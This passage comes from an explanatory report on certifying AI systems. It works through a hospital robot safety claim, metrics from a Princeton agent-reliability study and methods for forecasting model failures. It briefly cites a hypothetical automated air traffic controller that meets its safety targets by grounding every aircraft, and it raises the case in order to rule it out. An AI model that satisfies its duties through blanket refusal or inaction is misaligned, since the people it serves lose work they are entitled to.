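For a function that rarely has to act, the required chance of failure follows from the tolerable rate of harm and the rate at which the function has to act, as the controls manufacturer Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* Suppose that each hospital robot needs its emergency brake once in 5,000 hours, and that someone gets hurt whenever the brake fails. Each robot runs for 3,000 hours a year, so the first column applies:

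(1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 5,000) = 0.05

The brake is allowed to fail one time in 20, which is SIL 1. But this uses up the whole allowance and leaves nothing for other accidents, such as a robot reversing over someone's foot. If the hospital gives the brake only a tenth of the allowance, the brake is allowed to fail one time in 200, which is SIL 2. If people step in front of the robots every day, the second column applies instead, and the brake's own rate of dangerous failures has to meet the target.

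To earn a SIL, a function must have a low failure rate and meet the standard's requirements for redundancy and for how engineers design and check it. Counting a neural network's mistakes therefore covers only part of what the standard requires.

### As good as a person, or as safe as practicable

These tables help once somebody has decided how much harm is tolerable. A common standard is that the system should be at least as good as a competent person doing the same job. Suppose the hospital's records show that porters with trolleys injure someone once per 50,000 hours. The robots' target would then be half that rate. People understand this comparison easily, and it gives the examiner a number.

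The comparison has to be fair, however. If the robots avoid the crowded emergency department, the hospital should compare them with porters on the same quiet routes. Porters may also leave some collisions unreported that a robot's sensors would record. A software update might cause twenty robots to start making the same mistake on the same morning, which does not happen with porters.

The other answer is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law. In an example in IEC 61508, the worst class of risk is unacceptable in any circumstances. The next is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Below that, the owner may stop reducing the risk when going further would cost more than it is worth.

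The two tests can give different answers. Suppose softer bumpers would halve the injuries, cost £300 per robot and last five years. At the target rate, they would prevent 1.5 injuries over that time for £6,000, or £4,000 per injury prevented. Robots that already do better than porters would pass the first test without the softer bumpers, but the hospital would struggle to call £4,000 grossly disproportionate. Conversely, a robot could be much worse than a porter even after its maker had taken every practicable measure.

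The hospital should probably use both. The porters' record sets the maximum failure rate for the robots, and the actual rate should be as far below that as is practicable. Only the maximum makes a good testable claim, because what is practicable changes whenever a better sensor becomes available.

### The hospital's claim in full

All the details below are invented. An operating hour is an hour in which a robot is moving or has a delivery under way.

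| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intended function | The robots carry sealed medicine boxes between the pharmacy and the wards, and from ward to ward. They release a box only to a member of staff with a valid badge. Each month, at least 95% of requested deliveries arrive within 30 minutes without a porter's help. |
| Users and others nearby | Pharmacists, nurses and porters with one hour's training use the robots. Untrained patients and visitors, including children, may be nearby. |
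| Operating envelope | Wards, corridors and lifts on the approved map; level, dry floors; corridors at least 2 metres wide; lighting of at least 100 lux; a working wireless network; no fire alarm. |
| Configuration | The robot model, brakes, sensors, navigation software, map and lift software, at the versions in the attached list. The robots do not learn in service. |
| Failures and tolerable rates | **Severe:** a collision kills someone or causes lasting injury. At most one per 10 million operating hours, and never from a single fault. **Injuring:** anyone needs treatment after a collision, including first aid. At most one per 100,000 operating hours, counting severe collisions. **Minor:** a robot touches someone without injury. At most one per 1,000 operating hours. **Medicine:** a robot releases the wrong box or a spoiled medicine. At most one per 100,000 deliveries. |
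| Forbidden actions | A robot never enters a closed ward, blocks a fire door, obstructs an emergency team or leaves a box unlocked. |
| Outside the envelope | Within five seconds of crossing a limit, the robot slows down, moves clear of doors if it can do so safely, stops, keeps the box locked and calls a porter. A porter arrives within ten minutes. |

The three collision rates match aviation's first three rows, but the hospital's limits are stricter because each applies to all causes combined rather than to each failure condition. At the limit for injuring collisions, the fleet would average 0.6 a year and have about a 55% chance of a year without any, so one such year is weak evidence that it meets the limit. The limit for severe collisions allows one in about 167 years of the fleet's work. No trial could establish that, so the evidence has to come mostly from the design, such as the robots'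 low weight and speed.

### How a claim can fail before any testing

A vague purpose is hard to notice because people fill in the missing detail themselves. The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learners pick up the right distance from an instructor, but someone testing driving software needs it stated. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* so that the guidance fits many industries, and expects readers to explain and justify how they interpret those words for their own system. A hospital could do the same for every adjective in its claim.

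Claims also tend to omit what the system must never do. Fisher and colleagues call these prohibitions negative regulations. One of their examples is that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, should never have delivered radiation that hospital staff had not activated. Between 1985 and 1987 it was involved in at least six accidents, in which patients received hundreds of times the normal dose and suffered serious injury or death. Human operators know many such prohibitions without being told, so the people writing the claim may not think to include them. It may help to ask porters which instructions they would find insultingly obvious, such as "Don't park across the fire door", and consider those for the list.

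An operating envelope is of little use if nobody can tell when the system has left it. If the hospital had written "normal lighting", a robot with a dazzled camera might carry on at full speed, and the engineers could argue that the claim did not cover the collision. With a limit of 100 lux, the robot can carry a light meter to check it. Each limit should have a sensor or a named person to monitor it, and testers should deliberately cross the limits and count how often the robot detects it. Some departures will still go undetected, so the Safety Critical Systems Club includes an objective that the system tolerate inputs unlike those in its training.

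A system can also satisfy a safety claim by doing nothing. Fisher and colleagues describe an automated air traffic controller that prevents conflicts between aircraft by grounding them all. To rule this out, they specify how busy the system must be, for instance by setting the longest time an aircraft may wait for clearance in safe conditions. The hospital's requirement for 95% of deliveries serves the same purpose, because without it the robots could meet every collision target by never leaving their chargers.

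### Can a general-purpose model have such a claim?

The hospital can make its claim because its robots do one thing. A general-purpose language model may draft a letter and then suggest a drug dose, so it is less clear whether anyone could make such a claim about it.

There is a strong case that nobody can certify a model that is open to any request. According to Fisher and colleagues, current approaches to certification often assume that hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change during the system's life. These assumptions fit such a model poorly, because its users keep inventing new tasks. The severity of a failure also depends on the use, since a wrong number that is harmless in a pub quiz could kill someone in a prescription. A single failure rate over all uses would mostly reflect the mix of requests that happened to arrive.

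The case in favour starts from the fact that we already license people for specific jobs, although they can do many others. A driving test, for example, assesses only driving. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an AI agent a job specification that lists the tools and targets it may use, the actions it may not take, when it must stop or ask for help, what it must verify, and which actions need a person's confirmation. With such a specification, an examiner can define failures and count them.

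A model given a narrow job still has everything it learned in training, so an odd input may draw out behaviour unrelated to the job. A driving licence is granted on the assumption that the driver has common sense and wants to survive, but we can't safely assume the same of a model. Something other than the model therefore has to enforce the specification.

Suppose the hospital adds a language model so that nurses can tell a robot where to go. Ordinary software checks the model's output, accepts only a ward on the approved map or a request to repeat the instruction, and discards anything else. The hospital can then claim that the model picks the wrong ward in at most one request per 1,000 when staff speak English in a working ward with noise below a stated limit. If the hospital lets the same model answer patients' medical questions through the robot's loudspeaker, that claim no longer covers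 what the model does, and a claim that covered it would be very hard to write.

So a claim can cover a general-purpose model doing a particular job, within limits that other software enforces, but probably not the model doing whatever its users ask. Much of the work therefore falls to the organisation that deploys the model. The supplier can publish test results for stated tasks, but only the hospital knows its wards, its staff and what happens when a box goes to the wrong place. A firm that uses one model for fifty tasks would in principle need fifty claims, though it could reduce the number by grouping tasks that have the same users, permissions and worst plausible harm.

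## Measuring whether the system behaves the same way each time

Consistency is the extent to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result, so engineers can measure it only by running each test more than once. If a hospital tests its language model once on each spoken request, and the model sends a robot to the right ward for 80% of them, the nurses still don't know whether it would fail on the same requests every time.

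### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two AI agents attempt ten tasks, five times each. Agent A solves eight of the tasks every time and never solves the other two. Agent B solves every task in four runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 80%.

Rabanser and colleagues, a team based at Princeton University, separate such agents with a measure called outcome consistency:

Outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

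Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never solves the task, and 0 if it solves the task exactly half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
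| Chance of five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |

The last two rows are for a task picked at random and assume that each of agent B's runs has an independent 80% chance of success. AI developers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article, criticizes laboratories for publishing pass@k but almost never pass^k. Agent B looks nearly perfect on pass@k, which is a fair measure if someone can check five attempts and keep the best. A hospital sends each medicine once, so it should look at pass^k. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting success in all k runs.

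The same newsletter gives figures for early agents on τ-bench, a test in which an agent plays a customer service worker. In the retail part, the best agents solved fewer than half the tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter in every one of eight runs. If they had had a 50% chance of solving each task in each run, they would have solved only about 0.4% of tasks all eight times. Unless the actual eight-run figure was far below a quarter, those agents, like agent A, had a core of tasks they could nearly always do.

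Outcome consistency can mislead in two ways. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, so the score should always be reported with accuracy. Chance also inflates the score when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome, so its average score is 0.2. In general, chance adds 4p(1 − p) ÷ k to a task's expected score, where p is the true probability of success and k is the number of runs. An agent with a true 80% chance on every task would average 0.49 over five runs, although its true score is 0.36.

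### The test protocol

The Princeton team presented its study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The team tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 GAIA questions, which most people can answer but which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The second was the airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a simulated customer wants to change a booking or get a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

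The protocol has six steps:

1. Run each task five times with the same instructions. Where a model allows it, set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each piece of text, to zero.
2. Have another language model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and half-finished sentences.
3. Make one in five of the agent's calls to its tools go wrong, for instance by timing out or returning a server error.
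4. Alter the interfaces without changing the information in them. A departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and the field that holds it gets a new name.
5. After each task, show the agent the record of its own work and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded.
6. Have GPT-4o read the record, look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check, and rate how serious each error is.

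A hospital could copy most of this with a robot. Step 3 might mean switching off the wireless network halfway through a delivery.

### Turning the runs into scores

Rabanser and colleagues compare the paths an agent takes as well as its outcomes. They check whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions and, separately, whether the actions come in the same order. They also measure how much the cost and time vary. In their example, a data-analysis agent makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on the next for an identical request, which would make it hard to budget for even if both answers were right.

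Robustness is a ratio, which the team calculates separately for paraphrases, faults and altered interfaces:

Robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

Because this is a ratio, an agent whose accuracy is a steady 20% scores as well as one whose accuracy is a steady 90%.

The fault test makes 20% of calls fail, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries have a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so the agent receives an error in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). Most models score close to 1, but this is weaker evidence of resilience than the 20% fault rate would suggest.

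For confidence, there are two separate questions. Calibration asks whether stated confidence agrees with the actual rate of success. The team sorts the results into groups with similar confidence and calculates:

Calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of results) × |actual success rate − average confidence|

If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its calibration error is 0.2. The published calibration score is 1 minus this error.

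Discrimination asks whether confidence is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails:

Discrimination = the share of all success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence

A score of 1 means every success ranked above every failure, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Taken literally, the formula gives no credit for ties, while the usual version gives half credit. The difference could matter here because a model asked for a number from 0 to 100 may well answer 95 repeatedly.

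An agent can be well calibrated but bad at telling its successes from its failures, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which results to check. If an agent's confidence is always too high but is higher for results that are more likely to be right, staff can still check the less confident half and leave the rest. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, penalises both faults. The study uses 1 minus this score as its measure of predictability.

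The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is separate, and uses a traditional formula for risk:

Risk = the chance that a run breaks a rule × the average severity when it does

Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99% of runs and did catastrophic harm in the other 1% would score 0.99. Averaging that score with the others would hide the agent's most important flaw, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint.

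### What the tests found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that steady behaviour is easier on τ-bench because the agent has a short list of permitted actions, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

Scores for two OpenAI models give the detail behind that summary. They come from two pages of the Princeton team's online results, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In every row except accuracy, 1 is the best possible score.

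| Measure, on the 26 airline tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to altered interfaces | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

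The paper describes five runs of each task, but these figures fit three. An accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, the total for three runs per task. Five runs per task would total 130, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives 79.5%. With three runs per task, the outcome scores imply that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the two models' outcome consistency differs by only one task.

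By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. An airline would consider that a large improvement. Outcome consistency barely reflects it, because much of the gain came from tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed every time, which the metric already counted as consistent. The study's headline finding therefore depends partly on how it defines consistency. The definition is reasonable because it separates consistency from accuracy, but a buyer should also ask for the all-of-k figure.

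GPT-5.5's confidence scores were barely better than a fixed forecast. Its average Brier penalty was 0.156, while forecasting its overall success rate of 79.5% for every task would have given a penalty of about 0.163. GPT-5.2 did worse than the equivalent fixed forecast, with 0.305 against 0.239. The fixed forecasts do have the advantage of hindsight, because they use success rates known only after the tasks were run.

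Across all 15 models, calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, though most models remain badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at identifying their failures. Confidence is measured after the agent finishes a task, so even good calibration and discrimination would not help anyone decide beforehand whether to give it the task.

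Paraphrasing still reduces accuracy. Most of the leading models lose little on the airline tasks, but several drop sharply on GAIA. An agent that interprets a reworded question slightly differently may start with a different web search and never find the right page. Oddly, models handle broken tools better than casual rewording, though this is probably partly because the fault test was mild.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. One of the paper's examples turns "3 checked bags" into "a few bags with me---three total", which a reasonable clerk might take to include hand luggage. That example comes from a stronger style of paraphrase than the one used for the main results, but the same kind of author wrote both, and the only filter the paper describes removed very short texts. A hospital that tests a system with paraphrases should have a person check that they still mean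 the same thing as the originals.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The study attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. That would also fit its finding that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on each run but vary the order.

Recent models break rules less often, and the most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.962, but the average severity of its violations was 0.6. An average above 0.5 is possible only if at least one violation received the highest rating, which was also the case for GPT-5.2.

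### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a language model always takes the most likely next piece of text, the same input often gives different outputs because of how computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep many more digits, but a language model does billions of such sums, and the order can change from run to run.

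Batching is one reason the same input can produce different answers. A server handles requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. Another reason is that kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on the chip, may let parts of a calculation finish in a varying order.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore everything that follows. For an agent, one changed word might mean a different web search.

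Some variation in the Princeton results has other sources. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so the team had to use the suppliers' settings. GAIA agents use the live web, which can change between runs. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may phrase things differently each time. The measured inconsistency therefore comes from both the agent and its surroundings, as would the inconsistency a real customer experiences.

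An operator who runs the model on its own machines can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of every sum, however busy the server is, and keeping the same chips and software. The main drawback is lower speed, because the server can no longer rearrange the work in the fastest way for each batch. The slowdown depends on the model and the hardware, so the operator should time both versions on its own workload before deciding. A customer who rents the model through a supplier's online service usually can't control these conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents may be most accurate at a temperature above zero. In that case their results overstate how reliable the agent would be at its most accurate setting.

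Making a system deterministic is worth the effort for some purposes, because an investigator can then replay a failure exactly. If the replay gives a different answer on another machine, a hardware fault becomes a much more likely explanation.

Determinism does not make a system reliable, however. A deterministic agent scores a perfect 1 for outcome consistency even if it fails every task. The hospital's model might always send the robot correctly when a nurse says "Take this to Ward 7" and always wrongly when she says "Ward 7 with this, please". The testers would learn no more from five identical runs than from one, so they would have to vary the wording, voice and level of noise instead.

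### Would a more capable model settle the matter?

A model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can safely output 100% confidence every time. On this view, developers should pursue only accuracy, because reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep making harder tests as models improve.

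The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than this reply implies. An agent with 99% accuracy cannot score below 0.96, however its failures are distributed, because (2 × 0.99 − 1)² ≈ 0.96. The measure therefore stops being useful for comparing agents well before they reach perfect accuracy.

Discrimination is different because greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model will be less sure of its wrong answers. If the hospital's model handles 1,000 requests a day, 99% accuracy still sends ten robots to the wrong ward, and whether staff can catch those ten depends on whether the model was less sure of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, an article about an earlier draft of the study, that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but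 the low end looks about right for the robots, since it would mean one wrong ward a day.

The same article acknowledges that progress may speed up. It rejects a straight-line forecast from its data, which would make agents completely reliable within three years, because going from 90% to 99% is probably about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The two OpenAI models provide some evidence for both fast and slow progress. GPT-5.5 closed about 40% of the gap between GPT-5.2's overall score and a perfect one in less than five months. But most of that gain came from the predictability score, which improves when a confident agent succeeds more often, and consistency changed very little.

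### When variety is useful

Consistency can also seem like the wrong goal. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every morning would not be much use. The study therefore lets people change the weight of each measure, or leave one out, to suit the job.

That is sensible for the path an agent takes. A robot that finds another corridor when the usual one is blocked should not be marked down for it. But the brainstorming assistant is a poor example, because its outputs can vary while its outcomes stay the same. If success means giving a team at least three ideas it can use, the assistant can succeed every day with different ideas, and its outcome consistency will be perfect. It is hard to think of a job in which anyone would want success to be inconsistent. Where people complain that consistency gets in the way, they have probably defined success too narrowly.

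A supplier that is free to change the weights could easily try several combinations and publish the one that makes its product look best. Rabanser and colleagues chose their list of measures before running the experiments to avoid this kind of temptation. A buyer can insist on the same and write the weights into the contract before testing starts.

### How much can two benchmarks show?

The study covers a small part of what agents do, uses a single set of supporting software for each benchmark, and relies on an AI model for some of the grading. The team acknowledges these limits and calls its work a starting point. It plans to try other agent software and to have people check the safety grades.

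Of these problems, the AI judge affects the main results least. A program checks each airline task by comparing the final booking database with the correct one, and checks each GAIA answer against a stored answer. The consistency, robustness and predictability results all depend on those checks. The judge affects only the safety scores, where it is a greater concern because the judge, GPT-4o, is older than most of the models it graded and may miss some of what they do.

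The small number of tasks is a more serious weakness. With 26 tasks, one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, so rankings of models with similar scores mean little. Nearly half the original airline tasks were faulty. Removing them improved calibration for most models, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The general finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is better supported than any ranking, because it appears in models from three companies and on two quite different benchmarks. It may not hold for models released after May 2026.

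None of this shows whether a hospital's own system is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build tests from their own work and set minimum scores an agent must reach before it goes into service. They also think the minimums should be higher for an agent that acts alone than for one whose work a person approves.

For the robots, the nurses could write down fifty requests in the words they would really use, including the ones they mumble at the end of a night shift. The testers would play each request five times and report how many the robots got right every time. They would then repeat the test with requests reworded by other nurses, with a lift out of order, and after the hospital has renamed a ward. The model can signal uncertainty only by asking a nurse to repeat a request, so the testers should also count how often it asks when it would have been wrong and how often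 it asks when it would have been right. If the two rates are about the same, asking doesn't indicate a likely mistake, and the robot should show the name of the ward on a screen and wait for the nurse to confirm it.

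## Predicting in advance which tasks will fail

The agents in the Princeton tests reported their confidence after finishing each task, which is too late for a hospital deciding whether to send a robot or a porter. The hospital needs a forecast for each delivery before the robot leaves the pharmacy. The robot's average success rate isn't enough, because it is the same for every delivery.

### Learning from past failures

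An assessor is a second model that learns from the past successes and failures of the system in use. It takes a description of the system and of a task, and estimates how likely each result is (*Beyond the high score*, 2025). To build one, the hospital would collect records of a few thousand past deliveries, including whether each one failed and what staff knew before departure, such as the distance, the hour and the number of lifts. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can then use the same kinds of facts to estimate the probability that the next delivery will fail.

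The assessor can also use facts the robot never receives. For example, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that if a more powerful system has failed at a task, a weaker one may fail too. People who know the work should check that the forecasts make sense. An assessor that predicts success in empty and packed corridors but failure in half-full ones has probably learned a chance pattern in the data.

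An assessor that predicts a language model's failures from the text of the request may learn which words happened to accompany failure in the old data. Those words may not predict failure when the tasks change.

### Grading what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) describes each task by the abilities it demands instead of by its words. The paper calls its set of graded questions ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

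Each of the 18 rubrics grades one demand of a question from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions for every level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and recognising what one does not know. Five cover fields of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Time matters because ten easy sums are harder to get right than one. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

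In a classic psychology test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. That question might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with quantities.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Five people graded a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

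The team then ran 15 language models on the questions and measured 18 abilities for each. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was greater than the demand for natural science, plotted the success rate at each level of that demand and fitted a falling curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this level was 4.3. Because the model fails on half of such questions at that level, a safe working limit would be well below 4.3.

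A model's ability score, unlike its average, does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of those natural-science questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The profile also suggests why a model is likely to fail a question. A model with a logical ability of 2 will probably fail a question that demands 4, however well it does on everything else.

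### Forecasts for familiar and unfamiliar work

Comparing a profile with a question gives a rough forecast, and an assessor trained on the 19 numbers gives a better one. Zhou and colleagues trained such an assessor for each of the 15 models and compared it with two others that used the question's raw text. One averaged standard numerical codes for the words in the question. The other was an 8-billion-parameter language model that they trained further to predict success from the whole question.

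The table gives discrimination first (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect), then calibration error (0 is perfect). The averages cover 15 models and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Averaged word codes | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
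| Whole text, with a language model | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand scores separate successes from failures no better than the language model's predictions, but they are better calibrated. They also take much less computation once GPT-4o has graded the questions. Training took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

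The demand scores predict failure better than the word codes do on unfamiliar tasks. On new benchmarks, the assessor with word codes did slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o it scored only 0.40, meaning it usually gave tasks that GPT-4o failed a higher chance of success than ones GPT-4o completed. An operator choosing which answers to check would do better to pick them at random than to use this assessor.

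Even the demand scores work less well for the most capable models. For GPT-4o, discrimination fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts get worse on unfamiliar work mainly because the training questions cover too few combinations of demands, and also because too few are hard enough to challenge the strongest models. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than o1, so forecasting their failures well probably requires harder questions.

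Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This is close to the discrimination scores of 0.88 and 0.87 that the preprint gives for those two models on familiar tasks. If the article means the same measure, 88% is the share of success–failure pairs in which the assessor gave the success the higher chance, not the share of forecasts that turned out right. Always forecasting success would have been right for GPT-4o 71% of the time.

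### Forecasting the work of agents

Most of those questions need a single answer, whereas an agent may take dozens of actions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, forecast whether coding agents will solve a programming task, using a formula from the design of school examinations:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 points higher. Ge and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a new task from its description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution.

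*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that this method reached a discrimination of 0.841 on unseen tasks from one coding benchmark, and 0.786 when it used only the task description. The lower figure applies to most users, because someone with a new bug does not yet have the solution.

Even that figure may overstate how good the forecasts are. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. When they gave every task the same difficulty, discrimination was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. When they gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark, discrimination rose to 0.806, although such a forecast can't rank tasks within a benchmark.

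They therefore measured how well forecasts ranked tasks within each benchmark, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Their best method scored 0.399 on familiar benchmarks and 0.225 on new ones. *Messier* (2026) found a similar pattern. Forecasts of raw difficulty from a task's instructions scored 0.484, barely above the 0.465 from using the benchmark's average.

Differences between easy and hard benchmarks can also inflate ADeLe's scores, although differences between models can't, because each assessor covers a single model. A hospital has to rank its own deliveries, which resemble one another much more than a law exam resembles a chemistry problem. It should therefore expect lower discrimination than the published averages until it has measured discrimination on its own deliveries.

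Forecasts can be useful even when they are wrong. Krsteski and Meyer find faulty tests, such as tasks that nobody could complete, by looking for tasks that turn out much harder than expected. Similarly, if robots keep failing on a route that looks easy, the hospital should check the map and the doors.

### Tendencies as well as abilities

A model can do worse by becoming more cautious, but rarely by becoming more able. Suppose it has to choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless tries for the $500, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

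Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and give each question an ideal band for them:

P(success) = A × s(a(θ − l)) × s(a(u − θ)), where s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a sets how steeply the probability of success falls off, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. At either limit, the probability of success is about half.

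The team tested whether accounting for a model's propensities improves forecasts, using 360 questions. Half had no answer in the text supplied, so success depended partly on the model's tendency to answer when it should decline. Under neutral instructions, adding four propensities to the 18 demand scores raised average discrimination from 0.673 to 0.693. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the assessor, and too small to distinguish from chance when it was familiar. The gains are small, but they occur on unfamiliar tasks, where forecasts are weakest.

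### How well people foresee an AI system's errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024) found that the newer models of the time still failed on some tasks that people consider easy, and often gave a wrong answer where older models had avoided answering. The title's claim no longer holds as a general rule. Among the five Llama models in the ADeLe study, discrimination rose steadily with size, from 0.79 to 0.87 on familiar tasks and from 0.72 to 0.82 on new benchmarks, so the larger models' failures were easier to predict.

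But those forecasts came from an assessor with 19 measurements of each question, while a user has only a general impression of what is hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) estimated a model's chance of success in mathematics and coding from its internal activity before it produced any text. What was difficult for the model differed systematically from what people judged difficult, which is one reason a user's impression can mislead.

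In some fields, people are better at predicting which tasks a model will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on experiments that human experts had judged more predictable, but the models' own confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The experts may have succeeded because they were judging whether the information supplied was enough for anyone to answer.

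A model can also forecast its own success before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models' general ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable, and success on one task often did not carry over to another that used the same data. Similarly, a robot that handles pharmacy orders well may not handle blood samples as well.

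The hospital can test how well its staff predict the robot's failures by adapting the design of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Participants in that study see a model's answer to one question and predict its answer to a follow-up question, regardless of which answer they think is right. They predict first without the model's explanation of its reasoning on the follow-up question, and then with it. Nurses could predict which of fifty requests the robot will get wrong. If their predictions are more accurate than the assessor's, the hospital should add whatever the nurses are noticing to the assessor's data.

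### Choosing what a person should check

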